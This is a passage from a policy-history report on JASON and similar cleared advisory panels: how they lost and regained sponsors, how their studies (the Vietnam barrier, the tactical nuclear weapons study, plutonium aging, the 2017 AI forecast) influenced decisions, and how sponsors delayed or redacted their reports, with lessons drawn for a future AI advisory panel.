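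Others doubted there was any plot. A former intelligence official told Defense News that people were tempted to see "nefarious intent" in everything the administration did. The official had come across only one JASON study in more than a decade of intelligence work, and thought its findings "didn't really represent reality". Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon and National Security Council official, thought that cutting off scientific expertise was a problem but wanted to know who had used JASON's work. One person's experience of one study is weak evidence, but an office might drop a panel simply because it finds the reports unhelpful.

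No public document establishes whether the Pentagon cancelled the contract to silence a critic. Hilton gave a contracting reason, but an office that wanted to silence a critic could have given the same one. The offer of an electronic warfare study suggests that the Pentagon still saw some use for JASON, but it would also have helped the Pentagon deny having closed the group. Even the official who explained the contract to Aftergood did not know why the Pentagon had cancelled it, and the research and engineering office refused to discuss the cancellation.

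### The rescue, and Congress's protection

The NNSA intervened on 25 April, five days before the management order expired. On 6 June it gave MITRE an eight-month, $5 million contract for three studies, on cybersecurity, the detection of nuclear explosions at high altitude, and the aging of plutonium pits. The new contract was only for the NNSA (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies*, 2019), so it did not restore the other agencies' means of ordering studies. JASON did find other work that year, including a study of research security for the National Science Foundation and one on biological threats for the Department of Energy (Federation of American Scientists, 2019).

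The rescue left JASON heavily dependent on the agency that ran the plutonium programme, the subject of one of the three studies. There is no evidence that this influenced JASON's findings. But a panel that has just lost one sponsor has an obvious reason not to displease the next, and an AI panel rescued by the agency whose tests it reviews would be in the same position.

Members of both parties and both houses of Congress wrote to Acting Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan on 3 May 2019. They argued that the cancellation could damage national security by depriving several agencies of advice, and that a "permanent solution must be found" (quoted in Aftergood, 2019, *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs*). They suggested housing the group in the research and engineering office, another Pentagon office such as acquisition, or the NNSA. Aftergood thought it would be pointless to force JASON on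 an office that did not want it.

Congress then wrote JASON into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, which became law on 20 December 2019. The House had proposed requiring the Pentagon's acquisition office to seek a contract to support the group. The Senate bill had no such provision, but negotiators agreed on an amended version. The *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* (2019) records that they expected a single agreement covering multiple studies, the feature the Pentagon had tried to drop. The law directed the Pentagon to engage JASON "on an ongoing basis". It listed suitable subjects, including ways to defeat "existential and technologically-amplified threats", a phrase broad enough to include many of the dangers people now associate with frontier AI.

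An order to use JASON did not provide the money to run it. The Pentagon requested nothing for fiscal 2021, and Congress authorised $3 million for overhead, less than half of JASON's average yearly spending. An authorisation also only permits spending, and Congress normally provides the money in a separate appropriations law.

In the meantime the NNSA kept extending its temporary contract, which was planned for eight months but lasted almost two years. The contract grew to $12 million and ended in March 2021, according to Federal Compass' *Contract Award to MITRE Corporation for Program Management and Logistic Support*.

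The Navy's research advisory committee also had defenders, but Lobner notes that their efforts failed. The committee advised only the Navy, so no other customer was an obvious candidate to take it over. JASON had an agency that had money, wanted three studies done, and had a director who was answering questions from Congress about the group. These two cases suggest that having several customers helps a panel survive, although JASON's fame and its record on nuclear weapons may have mattered just as much.

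### Who holds the JASON contract now

MITRE still manages JASON. It was the only bidder when it won a new open-ended contract in February 2021, which is open to multiple agencies, according to HigherGov, which compiles federal contract records. The contract's maximum value was originally about $47 million. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave notice that it needed to raise this ceiling, according to GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026). The current management order runs from 1 March 2026 to 28 February 2027.

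It is less clear which Pentagon office oversees JASON. The text of the 2021 award in Defense Daily names the acquisition office, as Congress wanted. But HigherGov (2026) lists the latest management order as awarded by the research and engineering office, which dropped JASON in 2019.

The ordering period on MITRE's contract was due to end on 27 August 2026. In May the Pentagon began looking for an organisation to run the programme after that. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* describes a plan to limit the competition to university-affiliated research centres and federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are nonprofits that work almost wholly for the government. The Pentagon cited the "need for unbiased research". Unless the Pentagon has extended the ordering period again or signed a new contract, agencies cannot order new studies, though MITRE still manages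 the group.

JASON completed its latest study on plutonium in March 2026. Section 6129 of title 10 of the U.S. Code also requires the NNSA's administrator to "seek to enter into an arrangement" with JASON for an assessment of plutonium pit aging by 2030. Congress can therefore protect a panel by naming it in a statute, but this provision only requires the administrator to seek an arrangement, and it covers one subject at one agency. It would not keep the rest of JASON's work going if the main contract lapsed again.

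### The Defense Science Board

The defence secretary appointed the members of the Defense Science Board and could dismiss them without cancelling a contract. Secretary Lloyd Austin did so early in 2021, shortly after taking office, when he ordered hundreds of members of Pentagon advisory boards to leave during a review. The previous administration had placed political allies on another board, the Defense Business Board, late in its term, but Austin removed members across the boards, including many whose qualifications nobody had questioned. Pete Hegseth also dismissed the Pentagon's advisers in April 2025, before this year's merger.

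When a secretary dismisses a whole board, the motive is harder to identify than it was in Oppenheimer's case. The secretary may want to remove one critic, reward supporters, save money or start afresh, and the result looks the same from outside. Administrations of both parties have now dismissed whole boards, so members of any future board would be wise to expect it when the administration changes.

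The board belonged to the secretary, so no other agency could hire these advisers as the NNSA had hired JASON. FACA did not protect them either, since it does not give committee members job security. An AI panel appointed by a cabinet secretary would be similarly vulnerable unless Congress gave its members fixed terms and limited the grounds for removing them.

### Revoking a clearance today

Officials can still revoke an adviser's clearance, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with Oppenheimer's. The main precedent is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about Thomas Egan, a labourer who lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance. The court ruled five to three that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of the Navy's decision. The majority wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance and that predicting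 who might endanger secrets is a judgment for the executive branch.

Advisers still have some legal protection. A 1995 executive order generally gives people a written explanation and a chance to appeal within the government. Courts can also check whether an agency followed its own procedures, and they have heard some constitutional claims. An adviser is therefore more likely to win by arguing that officials broke the rules or punished protected speech than by arguing that they misjudged the risk.

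President Trump tested these limits in 2025 by ordering revocations directly. On his first day back in office, he revoked the clearances of about 50 former officials, most of whom had signed a public letter about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. In April he did the same to Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had defended the security of the 2020 election. In the same order, he told agencies to suspend clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs worked. A university or an AI company might hesitate to let an outspoken researcher join a cleared panel if the researcher's colleagues could lose their clearances too.

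In August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. They included Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the National Security Agency and one of the government's leading AI specialists. Nguyen was an employee rather than an outside adviser, but his case shows that people with scarce expertise can still lose their clearances.

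Four trial judges that year struck down orders that penalized law firms, in part by telling agencies to suspend the firms' clearances. The government appealed. In December 2025 another judge temporarily blocked the revocation of Mark Zaid's clearance. Zaid is a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. The judge found that he was likely to show that the government had acted unlawfully, but left officials free to revoke the clearance for other reasons through the normal process.

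These rulings would help an adviser most when a president openly announces a punishment, and much less if officials said nothing in public. A sponsor can let a contract end, after which the clearance lapses, or decide that the adviser no longer has a need to know. As Rabi pointed out in Oppenheimer's case, the government can still usually stop consulting someone without having to prove anything.

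### What a handful of cases can prove

A single case can establish that officials have a certain power and are willing to use it, and the 2019 contract loss also shows in some detail how that power works. Estimating how often panels survive takes many more cases. JASON lost its sponsor twice in more than 60 years and found another both times. Even if its chance of finding a new sponsor had been only 50% each time, it would have had a 25% chance of surviving both losses.

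The known cases are probably the most visible ones. A sponsor may quietly stop sending questions to a panel, or a member may soften a paragraph because the contract is up for renewal. Neither would normally lead to a hearing or leave a letter that someone could publish. Open breaks could be rare because sponsors respect their advisers' independence, or because advisers have learned what not to write. The public record fits both explanations about equally well.

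## Declassified studies and what governments did with them

A few JASON studies had visible consequences. In 1966, sixteen days after Jasons presented a design for a barrier of sensors and mines in Vietnam and Laos, the defence secretary set up a task force to build it. Most other studies have a weaker link to government action, and sometimes even their authors do not know whether there was one. Five cases show the range: the barrier, a study of nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia, one on nuclear testing, one on a rail gun for the Army, and a 2017 report on artificial intelligence whose forecasts readers can now check.

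### The Vietnam sensor barrier, 1966

By the spring of 1966 the United States had been bombing North Vietnam for a year, but troops and supplies still reached the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and footpaths through Laos. Seymour Deitchman, who was an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses when it managed JASON, recalls in *An Insider's Account* that JASON's members were troubled by the bombing and hoped to find the country a way out. George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara whether he would welcome a study, and McNamara agreed.

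Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) traces the idea of a barrier to Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who proposed a 160-mile line of minefields, barbed wire and strong points in January 1966. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that it would take six or seven Army divisions and up to four years. JASON then studied whether a barrier could rely mainly on aircraft and sensors.

Deitchman and five JASON members sketched the scheme in one afternoon. The full group then spent the summer in Santa Barbara, where generals, intelligence analysts and the US ambassador to Laos briefed them. The briefers contradicted each other on basic points. *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) records that they disagreed about whether trucks on the trail drove with their lights on.

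The design had separate parts for people on foot and for trucks. Aircraft would scatter small mines over the footpaths and surrounding slopes, and acoustic sensors would pick up the explosions when somebody stepped on a mine. Crews on patrol planes would monitor the sensors day and night and call in other aircraft to drop cluster bombs, after which aircraft would mine the area again. On the truck roads, sensors about a mile apart would detect engine noise. The system would use about 20 million mines, 10,000 cluster bombs and 1,600 sensors a month, and cost about $800 million a year.

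The Jasons expected the North Vietnamese to find countermeasures to the barrier within a few months, and advised building it only if the Pentagon kept improving it. They also warned that it would be hard to tell whether the barrier was working. They seem to have been blunter in conversation, since Deitchman recalls telling McNamara that the barrier had about a one in twenty chance of success.

McNamara went ahead with the project anyway. The Jasons presented the study on 30 August, and on 15 September he appointed a general to run the project, without waiting for the Joint Chiefs to comment. In October, *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended a system costing roughly $1 billion, with air-laid mines and acoustic sensors in Laos, much as the Jasons had described. The memo also quoted the summer study's finding that the bombing had "no measurable direct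 effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South, and advised against increasing the bombing.

This is unusually good evidence of influence. The dates fit, the memo uses the design, and Deitchman remembers McNamara opening the report at pages he had marked. But McNamara had already lost faith in the bombing and was looking for an alternative. The study probably determined what kind of barrier he tried, but it is less clear that he needed the study to try one at all.

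The results were poor in Vietnam and disputed in Laos. Marines began work on the Vietnamese section in 1967, but commanders took its sensors to defend the besieged base at Khe Sanh, where they proved very useful. Work on the barrier never resumed. In Laos, some 20,000 sensors fed a computer centre in Thailand that directed air strikes. The Air Force reported destroying or damaging 20,000 trucks in the 1970–71 dry season. Senate staff noted that the US embassy did not believe there were that many trucks in all of North Vietnam, although an Air Force historian later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks the North had imported. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks came all the way down the trail undetected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

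The Jasons had hoped that the barrier would ease the pressure to bomb. The bombing of the North stopped in 1968 for four years, but the aircraft moved on to the trail, where the government used the sensors to help find targets for more bombing.

### The moral criticism and the split among members

The Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history of the war, made JASON's part in the barrier widely known in 1971. The following June, young French scientists drove Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist and one of the study's authors, out of the Collège de France. Physics Today (1972) reported that Gell-Mann had come to give the third of four lectures. The audience wanted to hear about JASON instead, and he replied, "I am not free to answer," according to Science for the People, a group of radical scientists. In September about 300 people at a physics meeting in Trieste denounced five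 JASON members as war criminals.

The critics mainly argued that the Jasons had helped the Pentagon fight the war when they should have told it to stop. One critic, writing in Physics Today in 1973, cited a figure of more than seven million tons of bombs and other munitions dropped on Indochina and asked whether scientists who hoped to influence policy from within thought they had succeeded. A Jason quoted on the science-writing website The Last Word on Nothing remembered wanting to see "whether we could make any contribution", but also admitted that there was "a kind of glamour" in knowing secrets.

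The Jasons could say in their defense that they had told McNamara the bombing was failing and offered him an alternative. But the system they designed needed 10,000 cluster bombs a month, and they could not control whether it replaced other bombing or added to it. The critics were right about that risk, though nobody knows what McNamara would have built without the study.

JASON's members disagreed about the Vietnam War. *What is JASON?* describes some who treated it as a military problem they might help to solve, some who thought it a nasty business best ended by winning, and others who wanted nothing to do with it. Some opponents of the war left JASON, while others moved to civilian subjects such as energy and climate. Protesters did not distinguish between these groups. Steven Weinberg, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, wanted no part in the war, yet he was one of the five Jasons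 denounced in Trieste. He had helped to write a report against using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but could not tell anyone what was in it because it was still secret.

A cleared AI panel could split in the same way over military uses of AI, and its members would be no freer than Weinberg was to defend themselves in public.

### Nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia, 1967

Weinberg's report began with a remark by a senior Pentagon official, who reportedly said in the spring of 1966 that it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time" to keep the other side guessing. Tannenwald (2003), in *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, writes that four physical scientists were appalled and got the Pentagon's permission to study what would happen. Deitchman thinks McNamara or one of his assistants may also have raised the subject, because officers were talking about closing the mountain passes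 into Laos with nuclear bombs.

In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) asked what the military consequences would be if the United States used such weapons only on military targets and the war did not spread. The four spent a total of three months' labour on the study, drawing on earlier war games and field exercises and making some rough estimates of their own.

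They found that the main difficulty would be locating the enemy. In one exercise, a reconnaissance plane flew eight sorties over troops, tanks and trucks without spotting any. Nuclear weapons would destroy bridges and airfields, but against supply lines one weapon would do only about as much as twelve ordinary sorties, so replacing the existing air campaign entirely with nuclear weapons would take about 3,000 of them a year. Nuclear weapons could also block forest trails by knocking down trees. But "a tree can only be blown down once", and they guessed that 50,000 men could reopen a good part of the trails in a month or two.

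US forces were packed into 14 large bases. The report estimated that about 100 small nuclear weapons, delivered together from just outside the bases, would essentially destroy the American ability to fight in Vietnam. It concluded that US use of nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage if the enemy could not respond with its own, and would seriously harm the United States if the enemy could.

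Weinberg later admitted that the conclusions "were pretty much what we expected from the beginning" and added that he would not have helped write the report if he had expected different ones. His objections were mainly ethical, but he and his co-authors left ethics out because raising it would have made their analysis look less impartial.

Weinberg says the report's analysis was honest, and the text contains at least one result that was awkward for its authors: several hundred or more nuclear strikes could defeat a Chinese army that attacked in massed formations. A cleared reader could also have checked the estimates against the war games.

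But the admission does weaken the report as evidence, because a finding carries less weight when its authors would have been unwilling to report the opposite. Weinberg would not have taken part if he had expected nuclear weapons to work, and there might then have been no report. An officer who received the report in 1967 might have assumed that the authors had started with an open question.

The authors' views may also have affected which scenarios they chose. Tannenwald finds it curious that they ignored the actual US plans for nuclear war in the region but gave so much space to guerrillas armed with Soviet nuclear weapons, an unlikely scenario because Moscow controlled its weapons tightly. The choice of scenarios can bias a study's conclusions even when its calculations are correct. It would help if panel members wrote down their expectations before a study began, and if at least one of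 them expected something different. This would also help on an AI panel, since many AI researchers already have firm opinions about how dangerous the technology is.

The United States never used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but the evidence that the report influenced this is weak. Weinberg never learned whether it had any effect, and his co-author Freeman Dyson told Web of Stories, an archive of recorded interviews, that he did not know either. Deitchman concludes that the report had the desired effect, because he had often heard talk of "a few nukes" before the study and heard none when he returned to the Pentagon that autumn. He also warns that his memories are nearly 40 years old.

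McNamara did not remember the report, and told Tannenwald that he would not have needed it because he was already totally opposed to nuclear weapons. Tannenwald's research supports this. McNamara seems to have decided as early as 1961 that the United States should never use nuclear weapons first, and President Johnson did not want to be the president who broke the tradition of non-use. The report may have helped McNamara silence some careless talk of using nuclear weapons, but it probably did not change the decision. Such talk did not stop for good, and in early 1968 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked for a study of nuclear options at Khe Sanh.

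Later accounts sometimes give the report more credit. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained it under freedom-of-information law in 2002, and its public release followed on 9 March 2003, according to Kucia's *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*. Levi then wrote in *JASON's Tactical Lessons* that the nuclear option "was shelved after" the four physicists made their case. The timing is correct, but a reader could easily take this to mean that the option was shelved because of the report.

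### The test ban and the rail gun

JASON had studied nuclear test bans since its first years, beginning with how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. By 1995 the Clinton administration was negotiating a treaty to ban all tests, and it needed to know whether the United States could rely on weapons it no longer tested. Experienced bomb designers from the weapons laboratories joined the Jasons to study the question, and the group concluded that the weapons could be judged reliable without testing.

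The August 1995 study answered the strongest technical objection to a nuclear test ban, and Finkbeiner writes that it allowed the Clinton administration to sign the treaty. The timing fits, since President Clinton announced that same month that he would seek a ban on tests of any size. The United States signed in 1996, but the Senate voted against ratification three years later.

JASON's support probably made President Clinton's decision to seek a complete ban on nuclear tests easier to defend, especially because it came from outside the weapons laboratories. He might have made the same choice without it. The United States had not tested a weapon since 1992, Clinton already wanted a treaty, and the laboratory directors had also assured him that they could maintain the stockpile without tests.

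The rail gun case is simpler but rests on less evidence. The Army wanted a gun that used electric current to fire projectiles along a pair of metal rails, and the Jasons assessed whether it would work on a tank. They found that it could shoot farther and faster than ordinary artillery, but that making it small enough would take "too many miracles". According to Finkbeiner, the Pentagon's research and engineering office then ended the programme on their advice.

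If this account is right, JASON made more difference here than in the test ban case, because the Pentagon was paying for the gun and stopped. However, the account is two sentences in an article based largely on conversations with Jasons and their sponsors. It omits the date, the cost and whether the programme was already in trouble. A budget document or a letter from the official who cancelled the programme would settle whether the account is right.

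### A 2017 forecast about artificial intelligence

In January 2017 JASON completed a report for the Pentagon on the state of AI research and what the department might do with it. Unlike most of JASON's work, the report was public from the start, and enough time has passed to compare it with events.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* described a field "jolted" since 2010 by the unforeseen successes of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The report advised the Pentagon to follow and fund the fastest-moving areas, including deep learning. It also warned that deep learning systems were immature in their reliability, their resistance to attack and how far engineers could check or debug them, and urged the department to support a proper engineering discipline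 for AI.

The warning about reliability has held up well. As of late 2026, developers still cannot guarantee that a model will behave as intended in a new situation, and their methods for monitoring models are imperfect. The advice to invest in deep learning was also right, although it was not bold by 2017.

The Jasons were only partly right about where deep learning would lead. They thought it would become a building block in hybrid systems, alongside other methods they considered promising for translation and question answering. Today's leading systems do combine neural networks with search, software tools and other components, but deep learning took over translation and question answering almost completely. The Jasons also hoped that generative models might learn from much less data, but the models that succeeded used far more.

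The JASON report's biggest mistake concerned general AI, which it defined as machines able to perform any task a human might do. JASON told the Pentagon to spend only modestly on it because the area was not advancing rapidly, and considered AI that assists people much more promising. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* quotes the judgement that human-like AI was "at most a small part" of the technology's relevance to defence. JASON also wrote that most computer scientists considered fears that AI threatened humanity's existence "at best uninformed".

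Less than ten years later, a single general-purpose model can often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These models do not meet JASON's definition of general AI because they still cannot do everything a person can, but general AI turned out to be the area that most deserved attention. Even the assistants that JASON favoured are mostly general-purpose models, so its distinction between helping people and building general AI no longer holds.

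Most specialists at the time also expected slower progress than occurred. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) still reported that experts generally agreed that general AI was many decades away. In a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task within 45 years. But it also gave them a 10% chance of doing so within nine years, and the typical respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. The researchers took fast progress and its dangers more seriously than the JASON report suggested.

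A few individuals had made forecasts that look far better today than "many decades". Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028. The Pentagon had no sure way of knowing in 2017 whom to believe, but it could have asked for a range of forecasts, with probabilities, as well as the panel's agreed view.

Clearances probably did little to help or harm this forecast, because the important evidence was in published papers and inside companies, not in government files. The group's leaning towards physics may have mattered more. But the survey suggests that a panel of only AI researchers would also have been too cautious, though perhaps less dismissive.

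Pentagon spending on unclassified AI work rose from just over $600 million in fiscal 2016 to $927 million in fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. The increase is consistent with JASON's advice to invest, but it is poor evidence that JASON influenced spending, because private investment in AI was also growing quickly and many other people were telling the Pentagon to spend more.

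JASON wrote about AI again later in 2017, in a report for civilian health agencies that covered medical uses and data rather than general AI. JASON does not appear to have published a revised forecast since, though it may have written a classified one.

### Why influence is hard to measure

JASON does not formally track what happens to its studies. Finkbeiner found that most of them disappear into classified programmes or get lost in ordinary government decision-making. Sponsors praise the group in general terms and give hypothetical examples, so their praise cannot be checked. They may have good reason to avoid real examples, which could reveal a secret or embarrass a colleague whose programme JASON had criticised.

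The people involved remember the briefings differently. Deitchman recalls a meeting in 1966 at which McNamara asked questions about the summer's work. Hal Lewis, who then chaired JASON, remembered a lunch about the barrier and thought the nuclear study was "no big deal". Harold Brown, who had been the Pentagon's research director until about that time, was sure that nobody had briefed him on the nuclear study. Gordon MacDonald, then a senior executive at the institute that managed JASON, said in 1998 that the study had made a great impression on both McNamara and President Johnson, but McNamara had forgotten it.

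Some benefits would be hard to prove even with perfect records. The Jasons speculate that they have saved the government billions of dollars on technology that would never have worked. Verifying this would require knowing how long each programme would have continued without their advice. The clearest cases are when officials change course, as the Pentagon apparently did with the rail gun.

The Jasons' choice of stories also skews the picture. They like to talk about the test ban, the nuclear report and the rail gun, where they helped to prevent something harmful or wasteful. But a panel can have a great deal of influence without doing much good. Of the five cases, the barrier has the best documentary evidence of influence, and its own designers expected it to fail.

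Sponsors could make a study's influence easier to judge by recording what they planned to do before it began and, a year after receiving the report, what they had done and why. For JASON, this would take only a few dozen pages a year. The record could stay classified, as long as someone outside the sponsoring office could read it.

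## Publication records: what the public was allowed to read, and when

A report's sponsor usually owns it or has the right to check it for secrets, so delays and redactions give a rough measure of the sponsor's control over the findings. Both can usually be traced, because reports are dated and people who request them tend to keep the redacted copies. Five studies have good enough records to compare: three by JASON on plutonium pits, and two by National Academies committees, one on nuclear waste and one on the electric grid.

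### Three studies of aging plutonium

The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that about one in 30,000 of the plutonium-239 atoms in a pit decays each year, which knocks nearby atoms out of place and leaves helium behind. Weapon designers worried that the damage might build up until an old warhead failed. How soon the government needs a factory to make replacement pits depends on how long the existing ones last.

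In 2006 the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore were finishing their own estimates of pit lifetimes, and the NNSA asked JASON to review them. The laboratories compared two quantities for each type of weapon. The margin is how far the expected performance of the weapon's first stage exceeds the minimum needed, and the uncertainty is how wrong that estimate could be. A pit reaches the end of its life when the margin has shrunk to the size of the uncertainty. If aging removes a known amount of margin each year, then

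lifetime = (initial margin − uncertainty) ÷ margin lost per year.

In a made-up example, a weapon with a margin of 3, an uncertainty of 1 and a loss of 0.02 a year would last 100 years. With the same plutonium, a weapon that starts with a margin of only 1.2 would last 10 years. Engineers can therefore sometimes extend a pit's life by raising the margin, for example by changing the gas that boosts the explosion.

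Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007) reported in *Pit Lifetime* that most types of plutonium pit had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, and that the laboratories had ways to deal with the rest. The review is dated 20 November 2006, according to the Los Alamos Study Group (2012). Congress received its conclusions nine days later, and a campaign group put them online the same day, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Independent Review Confirms Plutonium Pits Last A Century* (2006). A fuller public version followed in January, but the complete report stayed classified.

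The finding was somewhat inconvenient for the NNSA, which was then promoting a new warhead partly by arguing that the old ones might become unreliable. The agency announced the results anyway, but noted that plutonium was only one of many parts that could age (NNSA).

The 2019 study was much smaller. In a short letter dated 23 November, the Jasons wrote that current assessments did not "indicate any impending issues for the stockpile". But they thought that the computer models might be unreliable for old pits, and that the laboratories had given research on aging too little priority for a decade. They urged the government to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible", because even in the best case some pits would be 80 years old by the time a factory was built. NNSA (2020) sent the letter to Congress the following April and agreed with its findings. The Jasons' detailed findings are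 in a classified appendix.

The third study covered the first five years of a ten-year research plan. In it, the Jasons found in March 2026 that the plutonium was "aging slowly". Their main recommendation was to run experiments that compress plutonium without setting off a nuclear chain reaction, if possible before fiscal 2030 and no later than fiscal 2035. In the same sentence, they recommended "establishing pit production capabilities that may be needed" to deal with any future problems.

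### How the 2026 summary came out

A notice restricted the two-page unclassified summary to the NNSA and its contractors, citing "Critical Technology." The notice is dated 29 January 2026, two months before the summary.

Lawyers for opponents of the pit programme wrote to the NNSA on 6 July that members of Congress and outside groups had asked for the summary without success. Savannah River Site Watch's *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026) quotes the letter and says that the agency ignored it.

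Later that month, the NNSA answered a request from the Union of Concerned Scientists with a copy of the JASON summary in which it had blacked out all the text. The NNSA cited exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers internal deliberations and legally privileged material. It did not cite the separate exemption for classified information.

The Union of Concerned Scientists published the blacked-out pages on 15 July. Dylan Spaulding, a senior scientist there, noted that the public had been able to read summaries of both earlier studies. Spaulding argued that if the new one supported the NNSA's plans, the agency would surely want people to see it.

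The formal public comment period on the NNSA's draft environmental review of pit production closed the following day. The draft gave plutonium aging as one reason for building new capacity, so the withheld summary was directly relevant.

On 7 August the NNSA released the whole text, redacting only a contact person's details. Opponents had threatened to sue, according to Savannah River Site Watch's *SRS Watch Files PEIS Comment on JASON Report* (2026). SRS Watch submitted a late comment on 13 August and again asked for the full report, which the NNSA has not released.

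The redaction is better evidence of the sponsor's control than the delay is. The NNSA took 135 days to publish the 2026 summary, counting from the date on its cover. It also took 135 days to send Congress the 2019 letter, which it liked, so a wait of four and a half months may be normal for the agency. But the NNSA withheld every sentence of the July version and none of the August version, although nothing about plutonium had changed in between. The agency may have wanted to hide an awkward result, or an official may have treated all outside advice as internal deliberation. In either case, the Jasons could not publish two unclassified pages of their own work until the sponsor agreed.

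### What each side took from the summary

Critics of the pit programme saw the summary as vindication. The study found that aging "doesn't pose a risk to the integrity of the existing U.S. stockpile", Spaulding said in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026). That slightly overstates the finding, since the Jasons vouched only for present performance and wanted more experiments before anyone predicted future performance. Nuclear Watch New Mexico argued in *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) that little, if anything, had changed since 2006. However, the Jasons reported that some effects of aging had begun to appear after 2010. Their summary gives no lifetime in years, so it neither confirms nor withdraws the earlier estimate.

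Fretwell (2026) reported in *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released* that the NNSA read the study differently. The agency can fairly say that the Jasons still want the country to be able to make pits. But they set no number or deadline for production, and "may be needed" is much weaker than "as expeditiously as possible". The NNSA's draft environmental review considered making up to 205 pits a year at two sites. A reader could accept everything in the summary and support a modest factory as insurance, but still oppose rushing to build a large one.

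Nuclear Watch New Mexico says all the new pits are for newly designed warheads, not for maintaining the existing ones. If so, aging has little to do with the case for production, which depends mostly on whether the country needs the new warheads. The Jasons did not address that question in the summary.

### Was the 2019 letter a favour to the NNSA?

The Jasons wrote the 2019 letter only months after the NNSA had rescued the group with a temporary contract, so readers could reasonably suspect that the letter favoured the agency in return.

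Some of the evidence fits this suspicion. The NNSA asked what else the government could do about aging "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability", so it already assumed that production would resume. The Jasons did not need to recommend it, but they did, and the agency and the director of Los Alamos later used their words to defend the programme. Earlier JASON work had been less helpful to people who wanted new weapons. Lewis (2009), in *JASON LEP Study*, quotes JASON's finding that there was no evidence that aging and refurbishment had made existing warheads riskier to certify. JASON's language on production had softened by 2026, when it again had a Pentagon contract open to several agencies.

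The NNSA gave a simpler explanation for the thin study. A Senate committee had asked for more than JASON could finish in one summer, so the agency, JASON and the committee's staff agreed to start with a short letter and consider a full study later. This explanation serves the NNSA's interests, but the letter supports it. The Jasons wrote that the laboratories had "briefly presented" their research programme and that a detailed assessment would need more information. For the 2006 review, they had heard briefings over two years.

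A lack of time explains why the letter was short, but not why its advice on production was so firm, since one might expect people who had seen less evidence to be more cautious. But a factory takes many years to build, so it can make sense to start before anyone knows whether the pits will fail. The Jasons also criticised the neglect of research on aging, which was awkward for the NNSA's laboratories but gave them a reason to ask for more money.

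The innocent explanation seems more likely to me than a favour, but the public evidence cannot rule out that dependence on the NNSA made the wording stronger.

The insurance argument is sound on its own. The Jasons repeated a milder version of it in 2026, after five more years of research, and that research could also explain the softer language.

A few documents would help settle the matter. If the parties agreed to shrink the study before the Pentagon cancelled JASON's contract in March 2019, the rescue cannot explain its size. Drafts of the letter would show whether the Jasons urged speed from the start or only after hearing from the NNSA. The classified appendix should contain any technical reasons the Jasons had for urgency.

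### Spent nuclear fuel, 2004–2005

Used reactor fuel is so hot that operators keep it in pools of water for about five years, often much longer. After the attacks of September 2001, a group of independent scientists argued that terrorists could drain a pool and start a fire "significantly worse than Chernobyl". In late 2003 Congress asked the National Academies for a classified report within six months and an unclassified summary for the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the pools, helped pay for the study.

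The committee delivered its classified report in July 2004. Getting the public version approved then took longer than the study itself. Wald (2005) reported in *Agencies Fight Over Report on Sensitive Atomic Wastes* that the Academies sent the commission a draft in November. A commission official objected to "aggregation," meaning that a reader could piece together something useful from the facts in the draft even though none of them was secret.

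In March 2005 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005) publicly criticised the secret report in an unclassified letter to Congress. It called some of the committee's attack scenarios "unreasonable" and said the committee had no sound technical basis for finding it prudent to move fuel out of the pools earlier. E. William Colglazier, the Academies' executive officer, called the commission's account incomplete and inaccurate, but neither he nor the committee could quote the report to prove it. Representative Edward Markey, who had read the report, complained that the commission was calling it too secret to release while publishing a detailed rebuttal, according to Salon's *A widening pool of nuclear worries* (2005).

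Diaz (2005), the commission's chairman, told a member of Congress that the two sides had settled their dispute on 30 March, the day Wald's newspaper article appeared. The commission had sent over the results of a new review the day before, so the article alone cannot have caused the agreement, though the growing attention may have helped.

The Academies published the report on 6 April. The National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006) contains every finding and recommendation from the classified version, some slightly reworded, but omits details that might help an attacker. In a later letter, Diaz wrote that it kept the "vast majority" of the information in the draft under review. Most of the text was therefore suitable for release throughout the nine months that the public waited to read it.

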